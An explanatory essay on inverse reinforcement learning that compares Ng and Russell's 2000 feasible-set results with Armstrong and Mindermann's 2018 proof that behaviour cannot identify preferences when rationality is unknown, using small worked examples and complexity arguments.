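# Did Ng and Russell (2000) already show what Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved about inferring preferences?

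## What Ng and Russell showed in 2000

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many different sets of preferences, including having none, explain the same behaviour equally well. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that if the agent's rationality is also unknown, its behaviour does not constrain its preferences at all. They also argued that favouring simple explanations does not solve this problem.

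Both results model choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action moves the agent from one state to another. It also has a reward function R, which gives each state a number and represents what the agent wants, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π specifies which action the agent takes in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the search for an optimal policy given a reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner is given the policy and tries to infer the reward function.

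Inferring the reward can be more useful than copying the policy because, as Ng and Russell put it, the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). A driver's policy is a huge list of reactions to particular roads, while the driver's reward function (stay off the pavement, get there soon) is much shorter and carries over to roads the driver has never seen. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell also mention a scientific use, finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

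The same abstract defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The results that follow depend on the behavior being optimal, meaning that the agent makes no mistakes and has no biases. In the basic case, the learner is also given all the transition probabilities and the complete policy, including what the agent would do in states it rarely reaches. Any remaining ambiguity therefore cannot come from noise or a shortage of data.

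### The condition on the reward

Suppose the agent takes the same action, a₁, in every state. This loses no generality, because the learner can relabel the actions separately in each state. Let P₁ be the transition matrix for a₁, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a₁ takes the agent from state i to state j. Let Pₐ be the transition matrix for some other action a, and write R as a column of numbers, one for each state.

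The value V of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its policy. That is the reward of the state itself plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists because γ is below 1. Multiplying by the inverse converts a list of immediate rewards into a list of long-run values.

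Now let the agent deviate once, taking a in place of a₁ and then returning to its policy. The immediate reward does not change, since it depends only on the state the agent is already in. Only the next state changes. So the deviation gains nothing exactly when the next state is worth at least as much on average under a₁ as under a, which in symbols is P₁V ≥ PₐV. (This needs γ above 0. An agent that ignores the future has no reason to prefer any action here.) By a standard theorem about MDPs, a policy that no single deviation can improve is optimal. Putting in the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

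(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a other than a₁.

The inequality holds row by row, so there is one constraint for each state and each alternative action. A reward makes the observed policy optimal exactly when it meets all the constraints. Juneja (2020), in a short review of the paper, notes that the condition captures all the solutions, though many of them are uninformative. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the constraints are linear in R, so if the rewards have upper and lower limits, the solutions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the set of solutions the feasible set, now its common name, and still describe IRL as inherently ill-posed because the set has many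 members.

### Two states

A case with two states shows what the condition does. From either state, action 1 leads to state 1 and action 2 leads to state 2. The agent always takes action 1.

Both rows of P₁ are then (1, 0), and both rows of P₂ are (0, 1). State 1 is worth R₁/(1 − γ), because the agent stays there for good. State 2 is worth R₂ + γR₁/(1 − γ), because the agent collects R₂ once and then moves to state 1. Subtract the second from the first and the discount factor drops out, leaving R₁ − R₂. Both rows of the condition come to the same thing:

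R₁ ≥ R₂.

If each reward lies between −1 and 1, the candidates (R₁, R₂) fill a square. The agent's behaviour rules out the half where R₂ is larger, leaving a triangle of infinitely many candidates, including (1, −1), (1, 0.9) and (−0.2, −0.7). The zero reward, (0, 0), is the midpoint of the triangle's longest side, where R₁ equals R₂.

A reward of zero everywhere fits the observed policy because every policy then earns the same total, so all are optimal. The same is true of any other constant reward, for any policy in any MDP.

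But the observation rules out half of the square, including the reward (0, 1), under which the agent would want to be in state 2 yet would never go there. The learner can rule out these rewards only because it assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell called this surplus of solutions degeneracy, and much of their paper is about how to pick one. An obvious fix is to require that the observed policy be the only optimal policy, which turns ≥ into >. This rules out the zero reward but not rewards arbitrarily close to zero, as Vaidyanath's review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reports from the paper. In the two-state case, the reward (0.001, 0) meets the stricter condition.

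They turned to heuristics instead. The first is to prefer rewards under which the observed policy wins by a wide margin. For each state, take the gap between the value of the observed action and the value of the next-best one, add up the gaps, and look for the reward that makes the sum as large as possible. The rewards need a bound, or the margin could grow for ever. The second heuristic is a preference for simple rewards, by which they meant small ones. The learner subtracts a penalty of λ times the L1 norm of R, which is the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. This kind of penalty tends to produce a reward function that is zero in most states. The full problem is to maximise

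Σᵢ minₐ [(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

over all rewards that satisfy the condition and stay within the bound, where P₁(i) is row i of the matrix P₁. A computer can solve this quickly by linear programming.

Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a student paper that follows the original closely, explains that the best reward stays a definite distance away from zero while λ is below a threshold λ₀, and is exactly zero once λ is above it. Vaidyanath's review describes the same threshold as a phase transition. Ng and Russell advised setting λ just below λ₀ to get the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

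The two-state example is small enough to check by hand. The quantity to maximise is 2(R₁ − R₂) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|). When λ is below 2, each unit of reward in the right direction adds 2 and subtracts λ, so the maximum is at the corner (1, −1). When λ is above 2, any non-zero reward lowers the total, so the maximum is at (0, 0). When λ is exactly 2, all rewards with R₁ at or above zero and R₂ at or below it tie. The penalty therefore doesn't change the solution here until λ is large enough to make zero reward in both states optimal. In larger problems, it can remove the reward from some states while leaving others alone.

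Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) prove the general version in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* and give a formula for the critical value, which is 2 in this example. They argue that the zero reward always satisfies the constraints and that, near zero, the margin can grow only at a limited rate per unit of reward. If the penalty per unit of reward is at least that limit, the zero reward is optimal.

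So the 2000 paper already contained both a preference for simple rewards and the failure of that preference when nothing opposes it. With the margin term removed, any positive λ returns the zero reward for every agent. The margin term keeps the answer informative, but its only justification is the intuition that a good explanation should make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. However, the L1 norm measures how large the rewards are, whereas the later argument about simplicity concerns the length of the shortest program that produces a hypothesis (its Kolmogorov complexity), so the failure of one measure does not prove that the other fails.

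The heuristics work when the assumptions hold. Zhu and colleagues tested them on a 16-by-16 grid in which the agent could move in four directions or stay put, with a 10% chance of a random move at each step. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, compared with about 0 for a random guess. The best policy for the recovered reward chose the same action as the true policy in 94% of states. Since the constraints force the observed policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, the other 6% are presumably states where the two policies' actions tie under that reward.

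### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

To assess how serious it is that so many rewards survive, Amin and Singh separated two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability covers rewards that differ only in how they are written down. Multiplying every entry of a reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every entry, changes no decision in any environment. To remove this ambiguity, they rescale every non-constant reward so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, the reward (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

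In the two-state example, every reward strictly inside the triangle rescales to (1, 0). So the infinitely many rewards that seemed to be rival explanations are one explanation in different units, plus the constant rewards along the edge. This also reveals a weakness of the L1 penalty, which is lower for (0.5, 0) than for (1, 0.5) and so ranks it as simpler, although an agent would behave identically under either.

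Experimental unidentifiability is the more serious kind, and showing it requires a third state. Let action 3 lead to state 3, and let the agent still always take action 1. The condition now requires R₁ ≥ R₂ and R₁ ≥ R₃ but doesn't determine how R₂ and R₃ compare. After rescaling, the rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) both fit, though they represent different preferences. An agent that could no longer reach state 1 would go to state 2 under the first and to state 3 under the second. Lazzati and Metelli are interested in the feasible set because of this difficulty, since a learner who uses the wrong reward from the set in a new environment may get the wrong behaviour there.

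Amin and Singh showed that more observation can resolve the ambiguity if the learner can change the environment. Russell's own definition of IRL, as Fischer quotes it, includes measurements of behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", while the theorem of 2000 concerns a single environment. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the learner first has the agent choose between staying in one state and switching to another, and repeats this with different pairs until it has identified the best and worst states. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If rewards are rescaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. If the agent stays, the state is worth at least that much, and if it gambles, at most that much. Each choice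 halves the range of possible values, so ten rounds fix a reward to within about a thousandth, and the learner can test all the remaining states at once. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

Few experimenters can change an environment's dynamics like this, and Amin and Singh also tried a weaker version in which the learner could only add walls to a 10-by-10 maze. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. They first gave the margin-and-penalty rule a single maze to learn from, trying 100 random mazes and ten values of λ. Even with the best combination of maze and λ, the rule got some cell's reward wrong by more than 5 on average.

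The zero reward remains possible however many environments are combined, because it satisfies the constraints of every one. Amin and Singh class this as representational unidentifiability and require their procedure to find the right reward only if the true reward is not constant. If it is constant, the procedure may return anything. They had little choice, because an agent indifferent to everything may behave exactly like one with real preferences, so a method that always recognised the first would have to misread the second. The exception matters little in practice, since people seldom study an agent they believe to be indifferent to everything.

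Their other requirement is much harder to meet, because the agent has to behave optimally in each of these environments. Ng and Russell knew that real agents do not. The Gradient notes that they listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later research, and according to Vaidyanath they hoped to handle noise in the agent's choices and to find rewards that explain behaviour in one region of the state space at a time. Their theorem covers none of this. According to Zhu and colleagues, when someone applies the method to an agent that pursues one subgoal after another, the constraints tend to conflict and the program is likely to return the zero reward, which they call useless to researchers. To avoid this, they cut the record of behaviour into stretches and treat the agent as optimal within each. This requires knowing when each stretch ends, and in their demonstration, where an agent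 chases a target around a grid, they supplied those moments themselves.

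## What changes when the agent's rationality is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped Ng and Russell's assumption that the agent is optimal and concluded that behaviour then leaves the reward function completely open. (The NeurIPS conference published their paper in 2018, hence the usual date.)

It is fair to ask what was new about this. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell had already named degeneracy as a key issue in every version of the problem they treated. Both papers include a reward of zero everywhere as an explanation that fits any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Ng and Russell for the unidentifiability of rewards, describe their finding as "another form of unidentifiability", and call the proof of their first theorem trivial. They also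 construct three uninformative explanations of behaviour, and two of the three rewards involved pass Ng and Russell's test.

Ng and Russell assume that the agent is optimal, so their learner only has to infer what the agent wants, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's learner also has to infer how well the agent pursues it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. If the student is optimal, then losing sleep over the deadline and missing it must be what the student wanted. Most people would say instead that the student wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work, but both explanations fit everything the student did.

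### Planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann separate what an agent wants from how it acts by describing it as a pair (p, R). The reward function R now gives a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of state and action. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. One planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while another might plan only two steps ahead.

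The learner knows the environment and the whole policy π, so it again has no shortage of data. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with π if p(R) = π. Ng and Russell fix p as the optimal planner and solve for R, while Armstrong and Mindermann have to infer both p and R from this one equation.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. For the proof, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. They also prove that any planner capable of producing π produces it for some reward. Observing π therefore eliminates no rewards, and it eliminates only the planners that never return π.

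Counting planners in the two-state example shows how little a learner can infer about the reward from behaviour alone. Action 1 leads to state 1, action 2 leads to state 2, and the agent always takes action 1. Suppose that each state's reward can only be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine reward functions. There are four deterministic policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 planners. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners, 65,536, assign it the observed policy. The number is the same for (1, −1), under which the agent behaves perfectly, and for (−1, 1), under which it could not do worse. If a learner initially considers all planners equally likely, whatever the reward, watching the agent will not change its beliefs about the reward.

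Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with probabilities. The probability of a policy given a reward is an average over planners, weighted by each planner's probability, so it is undefined until someone supplies the weights. Assuming optimality puts all the weight on one planner.

When the planner is unknown, the whole square of candidate rewards is therefore admissible, including the half where R₂ is larger than R₁ and so the point (0, 1). In this small example, two planners are enough to cover the square, if both break ties in favour of action 1. The optimal planner accounts for the original triangle below the diagonal, and a planner that always returns the worst policy accounts for the other triangle. With a third state, these two planners no longer suffice. Under the reward (0, 1, −1), going to state 1 is neither the best nor the worst choice, so explaining it requires another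 planner, such as the one in the proof.

### Three degenerate pairs and a sign flip

Theorem 1 permits any reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that anyone can construct directly from the policy.

One pair combines the zero reward with the indifferent planner p_π, which returns π for every reward. This is the planner used in the proof.

Another explanation combines the greedy planner with a reward R_π. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. R_π gives 1 to the action that the observed agent takes in each state and 0 to all other actions. A greedy agent with this reward does exactly what the observed agent does. Under this explanation, the agent took every action because it wanted to take precisely that action.

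The remaining pair reverses this by combining the anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −R_π, which gives −1 to the observed action and 0 to the others. The agent therefore always takes the observed action, even though its reward function ranks that action lowest.

The reversal works for any pair, including the correct one. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so that −p treats each reward as its opposite. If (p, R) is compatible with the policy π, then so is (−p, −R), because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. An account that swaps all of an agent's likes and dislikes, and reverses its planner to match, therefore fits the behaviour as well as the true account does. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, calls the negative of a fully rational planner "fully anti-rational". Such an agent must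 be highly capable, since finding the worst policy takes as much skill as finding the best.

### Which of these rewards an optimal agent could have

Ng and Russell gave rewards to states, whereas R_π gives them to actions, so their condition needs a small extension before it can sort these cases. Later researchers treat the two versions as one idea. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) defines the feasible set for rewards on state-action pairs and credits it to Ng and Russell, and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats state-only rewards as a restriction of that set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) proves the extended condition for tasks of fixed length, which is that in every state, no action the agent avoids may be worth more than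 the one it takes. The same test works with discounting. It differs from the state-only version only in that a deviation changes the immediate reward as well as the next state.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the three degenerate rewards come out as follows, in every state of every environment.

| Reward | Value of keeping to the policy | Value of deviating once | Could an optimal agent have it? | Planner in the 2018 pair |
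|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, since all actions tie | Indifferent |
| R_π | 10 | 9 | Yes | Greedy |
| −R_π | −10 | −9 | No | Anti-greedy |

R_π satisfies even the stricter condition, with > in place of ≥, because it makes the observed policy the only optimal one. −R_π fails in every state, because each action the agent takes is the worst one available. The sceptic is therefore right about two of the three rewards but wrong about −R_π, which would lead a learner to do the opposite of what the agent wants.

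Even the point about R_π depends on extending rewards to actions. If rewards depend only on the state, only constant rewards fit an agent that alternates between the two states. Leaving state 1 is optimal only if state 2 is worth at least as much, and leaving state 2 is optimal only if the reverse holds. The two values must therefore be equal, which forces R₁ = R₂. If rewards can also depend on actions, R_π fits this agent as it fits any other.

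The zero reward fits the observed policy in both papers, but for different reasons. In Ng and Russell, it fits because all policies are equally good under it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's pair (p_π, 0), it fits because the planner p_π never uses the reward. Replacing zero with (0, 1) shows the difference. An optimal agent with that reward would go to state 2, so the reward no longer fits the observed policy in Ng and Russell's setting, but p_π still returns that policy. Any reward would work in the 2018 pair, and zero is just a convenient choice.

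### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose the learner now acts on the agent's behalf in the same environment. The regret of its policy is the best possible return under the agent's true reward minus the policy's own return under that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on this regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose observed reward may be wrong in arbitrary ways. Whatever policy the learner chooses, its regret under some reward is at least half the maximum regret across all policies and rewards.

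Everitt and colleagues' proof pairs each reward with its reverse. They work with rewards between 0 and 1, a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but the argument carries over. If R is the reward whose best return, M, and worst return, m, are furthest apart, the maximal regret is M − m. If the learner's policy earns v under R, its regret is M − v. Under −R the same policy earns −v and the best policy earns −m, so the regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one must be half of that or more. By Theorem 1, the observed behaviour cannot rule out either R or −R.

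In the two-state example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the agent starts in state 1, and rewards depend only on states. Every policy collects the same reward at the start, and the discounted weights of all later steps add to 9. Under the reward (1, −1), the best policy stays in state 1 and earns 1 + 9 = 10, while the worst moves to state 2 and stays there, earning 1 − 9 = −8. The maximal regret is 18, so the bound is 9.

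A learner that copies the agent and stays in state 1 risks the full regret of 18, because the true reward may be (−1, 1). Alternating between the states is safer. The learner is then in state 2 for steps with a total weight of about 4.74 and in state 1 for the other 4.26. Each unit of weight in the wrong state adds 2 to the regret, so the regret is about 9.47 if the reward is (1, −1) and 8.53 if it is (−1, 1). The worst case, 9.47, is just above the bound. Choosing the state by a fair coin toss at each step lowers the worst case to exactly 9, so the most cautious policy does not use what the learner saw the agent do.

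If the learner knows that the agent is optimal, it can copy the agent with zero regret, because the observed policy is optimal for every reward in the triangle. Ng and Russell's ambiguity therefore does no harm until the environment changes, whereas the 2018 ambiguity can lead to the maximum regret immediately. This is a worst case, though, and the bound doesn't show how often it would occur. Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal" in their introduction. That is true of copying in this example, but the theorem guarantees only half the maximum.

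Regret can also measure how irrational the agent is under a given pair. It is zero for (p_π, 0) and for (p_g, R_π), where p_g is the greedy planner, and it is 1 at every step for the anti-greedy pair. (A footnote in the paper gives −1, but regret cannot be negative under the paper's definition.) Ng and Russell's solutions are exactly the rewards under which the agent has no regret in any state.

Assumptions about the agent can range from perfect rationality to none. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared limit on how much return it loses, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss stays within its limit. In the two-state example, staying in state 1 loses 9 × (R₂ − R₁) when R₂ is larger. A limit of 0 gives Ng and Russell's triangle. A limit of 9 allows seven-eighths of the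 square, and a limit of 18 allows all of it, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

Kim and colleagues prove that several demonstrators, none of them close to optimal, can together reveal the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator, if their behaviour covers enough of the possibilities. A learner therefore doesn't need perfectly rational demonstrators. But the proof assumes that the declared limits don't exclude the rewards the learner is looking for, and the learner can't check this by watching the demonstrators.

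### Whether more environments help

Amin and Singh's procedure recovers an optimal agent's reward from the agent's behavior in environments that the learner designs. Armstrong and Mindermann state in their abstract that this approach fails when the agent's rationality is unknown. In the body of the paper, they claim only that observing many tasks does not "necessarily" resolve the ambiguity.

The careful version is better because new environments eliminate some explanations. If the two actions are swapped, so that action 1 now leads to state 2, an agent that cares about being in state 1 will switch to action 2. The greedy planner with the old R_π still picks action 1, so the switch rules out that pair. It also rules out the indifferent planner if that planner returns the same policy in every environment.

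A planner that takes only a reward as input can't describe how an agent adapts to a new environment, so Shah and colleagues add the environment as a second input. This makes the indifferent planner possible again, since it can return whatever the agent does in each environment while ignoring the reward, and Theorem 1 then holds for any number of environments. In response, they require the agent to plan the same way across similar tasks, with a reasonably simple planner.

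This requirement does not rule out the sign flip. If −p responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative, then (−p, −R) predicts the same choices as (p, R) in every environment, and −p plans just as consistently as p. Shah and colleagues give the example of an optimal agent, whose behaviour fits equally well with an agent that minimises the negative of the true reward.

The flip also defeats Amin and Singh's procedure. Suppose an optimal agent values three states at 1, 0.6 and 0. It can stay in the middle state or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. It stays when α is above 0.4. Now suppose an anti-rational agent has the reversed values 0, 0.4 and 1. For this agent, the gamble is worth α and staying is worth 0.4. It chooses the option it values less, so it also stays when α is above 0.4, and no choice of α distinguishes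 the two agents.

A learner who knows that the agent is optimal can conclude that the values are 1, 0.6 and 0, up to the choice of units. A learner who knows only that the agent is either perfectly rational or perfectly anti-rational can narrow the values to two candidates, each the reverse of the other, but further experiments of this kind will never settle which is right.

Quite modest assumptions can settle it. Shah and colleagues try assuming either that the agent is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the reward in some of the tasks. If the agent does well by a reward the learner knows, that rules out the flipped planner, which would have done badly. A commenter under Armstrong's post makes a similar point, that someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, has given good evidence against any reward that favours the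 stabbing. Armstrong agreed that rejecting a particular reward is easy, but replied that a great many others remain and that nobody had spelled out the obvious assumptions in enough detail to exclude them. Making the sandwich is evidence only for an observer who already believes that people generally avoid what they hate.

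## Whether preferring simple explanations solves the problem

Theorem 1 is a "no free lunch" result, a proof that data alone cannot favour one hypothesis over its rivals. Such results are common, and the usual response is to assume that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann say their main result is that this assumption does not solve the problem for preferences.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which preferring simple explanations works. A learner must find a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, given only that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at 0. A learner that considers all functions equally likely therefore gives each of those values the same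 probability. Most people would guess f(x) = x. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), counted modulo 19, also fits the three points, but it gives 9 at 0. A learner that prefers shorter formulas will choose f(x) = x.

The formal version gives each hypothesis a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) that the no-free-lunch theorems for search methods do not apply under such a prior. Armstrong writes that he initially thought complexity might solve the problem of inferring preferences too.

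There is reason to doubt that preferring simple explanations will solve the problem, though. The two functions in the example disagree about 0, so choosing well between them improves predictions, whereas all compatible pairs predict exactly the same behaviour. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out the kind of guarantee about prediction that simplicity priors offer. Under logarithmic scoring, a learner that averages many predictors does at most −log w worse in total than any one of them, where w is that predictor's initial weight. Two pairs that produce the same policy count as the same predictor, so the guarantee holds whichever of them gets more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner can already predict the agent perfectly but still needs to know what the agent prefers.

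### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

Armstrong and Mindermann write K_L(p, R) for the length of the shortest program in language L that outputs the pair (p, R). They consider four ways of converting one compatible pair into another. Three produce the degenerate pairs (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), and the fourth flips the signs of both planner and reward. A language is c-reasonable if none of these conversions increases K_L by more than c bits.

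The proof builds a program in three steps:

1. Start with the shortest program that outputs any compatible pair (p, R).
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R, which gives the policy π.
3. Add instructions that build a degenerate pair from π. For the greedy pair, these are a short function for R_π and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward.

The added instructions are the same length however complicated the agent is, so in a c-reasonable language the three degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7). By Proposition 8, the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) also differ by at most c bits, because the program only needs two minus signs to turn one pair into the other, and flipping the signs again restores the original pair.

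The proofs are this short because the definition of a c-reasonable language already assumes that short programs can do the conversions. This is believable, since each conversion takes a line or two in an ordinary programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that there are exceptions. Someone could design a language in which the string "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

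This difficulty affects every use of Occam's razor. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that "the choice of language is part of the inductive bias". A preference for simplicity therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the language. Armstrong and Mindermann choose by intuition, counting a language as reasonable if its c feels low enough.

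### How much c bits can matter

Under a prior of 2^(−K), a 2-bit gap in complexity gives odds of 4 to 1, and a 10-bit gap about 1,000 to 1. A line of Python that builds R_π from π has about 30 characters, or 240 bits at 8 bits each, and a gap that large would give odds of more than 10⁷⁰ to 1. A more compact language would need far fewer bits, but two pairs of "comparable complexity" in the paper's sense can still have very different probabilities.

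One NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submitted version objected that the constant, then called C, had no upper bound. A theorem placed the degenerate pairs among the simplest ones, but the size of that group grew exponentially with C. The reviewer asked for a limit on C to make the results meaningful. The published version defines c-reasonable languages more carefully but still gives no number for c.

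Even a small gap in complexity matters for the sign flip, and so does its direction. In the two-state example, suppose the learner has narrowed the rewards to (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and maximises expected reward. If the pair containing (1, −1) is 2 bits simpler, that reward has probability 0.8, the average reward is (0.6, −0.6), and the learner goes to state 1, as it would if it were certain of (1, −1). If the other pair is 2 bits simpler, the average is (−0.6, 0.6) and the learner goes to state 2, which is the worst possible policy when the true reward is (1, −1).

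Proposition 8 leaves open which pair the prior favours. The pairs may be equally complex, since a program that looks for the minimum need be no longer than one that looks for the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity "fails to distinguish" a reasonable reward from its negative, but they proved only that complexity cannot separate the two by more than c bits. A single bit could be enough for a learner like this one to choose between them, though nobody has given a reason why that bit should favour the reasonable reward.

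The same averaging limits the harm from the zero reward, which adds nothing to the average. Even if (p_π, 0) had 99.9% of the probability and the intended pair had the rest, the learner would still act on the intended reward. The reward R_π is a bigger problem, because a learner that acts on it will copy the agent, including its mistakes.

### Other measures of simplicity

The greedy pair seems to be a short but slow program. To choose an action, the greedy planner evaluates R_π for every available action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy again. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann therefore try two measures that add either the running time or its logarithm to the program's length.

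Adding a charge for running time does not remove the problem. The indifferent pair, whose planner ignores the reward and follows the policy, takes about as long to run as the policy itself, so the charge does not count against it. The greedy pair could take longer, because its planner may run the policy again for each action it compares. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward function's source code, recognise that it has the form of R_π (which rewards the action the policy would take), and run the policy once. With a logarithmic charge this shortcut hardly matters, since running the policy 1,000 times adds only about 10 bits.

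Armstrong and Mindermann also reject limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, because the greedy planner and the zero reward are both about as simple as possible. Requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three standard degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest from these cases that no form of simplicity will solve the problem. According to a more careful editor's note above Armstrong's informal version, the proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity and merely suggests that other penalties would fail. For example, the proof does not cover Ng and Russell's L1 penalty.

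### Whether the intended explanation is more complex

Proposition 7 puts the degenerate pairs within c bits of the minimum, but it doesn't establish which pair is at the minimum. That could still be the intended pair, which people would accept as a sensible account of what the agent wants and where it goes wrong. But Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for a human policy, any reasonable pair is well above the minimum (Conjecture 9). Their arguments for this are mostly qualitative because, they say, a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem.

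They first argue that human irrationality is complicated. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed what those people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to include the size of this effect as well as its existence. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask why. Because a pair specifies the agent's regret in every state, it contains a lot of numerical information about biases.

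Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks. Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common preferences violate standard decision theory, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one account of a person's biases therefore adds information about whoever chooses it. Finally, they argue that philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers have all looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, and none has found one.

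The conjecture is easy to believe in the two-state example. The indifferent pair needs only the instruction "take action 1" and a zero, whereas the sensible pair needs a planner that can find the best policy for any reward. But suppose that an agent in a maze of a million cells always takes the shortest route to the exit. With four directions to choose from, a list of its actions takes two million bits. A general search procedure and a reward at the exit produce the same list from a far shorter program. A degenerate pair also has to specify the policy somehow, and if the shortest way to do so is through the sensible pair, the degenerate pair comes out slightly longer. (The sensible pair could still lose narrowly, since its planner must handle every reward, and a procedure for reaching one particular exit may be shorter.)

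In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that humans might be like this. Under his Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, no program that produces a person's behaviour is shorter than the shortest one that works through the intended pair. He did not believe the hypothesis, but he thought Armstrong and Mindermann had given almost no evidence against it. He argued that human biases are complex, but that the shortest description of human behaviour must be complex too, because the behaviour comes from a huge neural network in a varied environment. He added that extra information need not mean a longer program, because any way of generating a policy contains more information than the policy. He also gave little weight to the failed searches, since physicists have not finished their work either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity misleads them.

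These replies are good, and the argument from disagreement has another weakness. Cultures differ in their views of rationality, which shows that several pairs are reasonable. A learner that found any one of them would have avoided the degenerate solutions, so needing bits to choose among them does not show that they are all complex.

Armstrong answered with a sharper version of the argument about information. The intended pair yields the policy π and also a bias function B, which gives the agent's regret in each state. The pair must therefore be at least about as complex as the shortest program that outputs both. For the degenerate pairs, the bias function is trivial. By a standard identity, up to a small constant,

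K(π, B) = K(π) + K(B | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for the policy and the last term is the number of extra bits needed to get B from it. If that term is large, the intended pair is much more complex than the policy, and Armstrong is right.

Kokotajlo replied that this argument assumes its conclusion. If his hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the intended planner and reward, and B follows from it with almost no extra bits. Armstrong granted that a simple route from policy to biases might exist, but he took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it.

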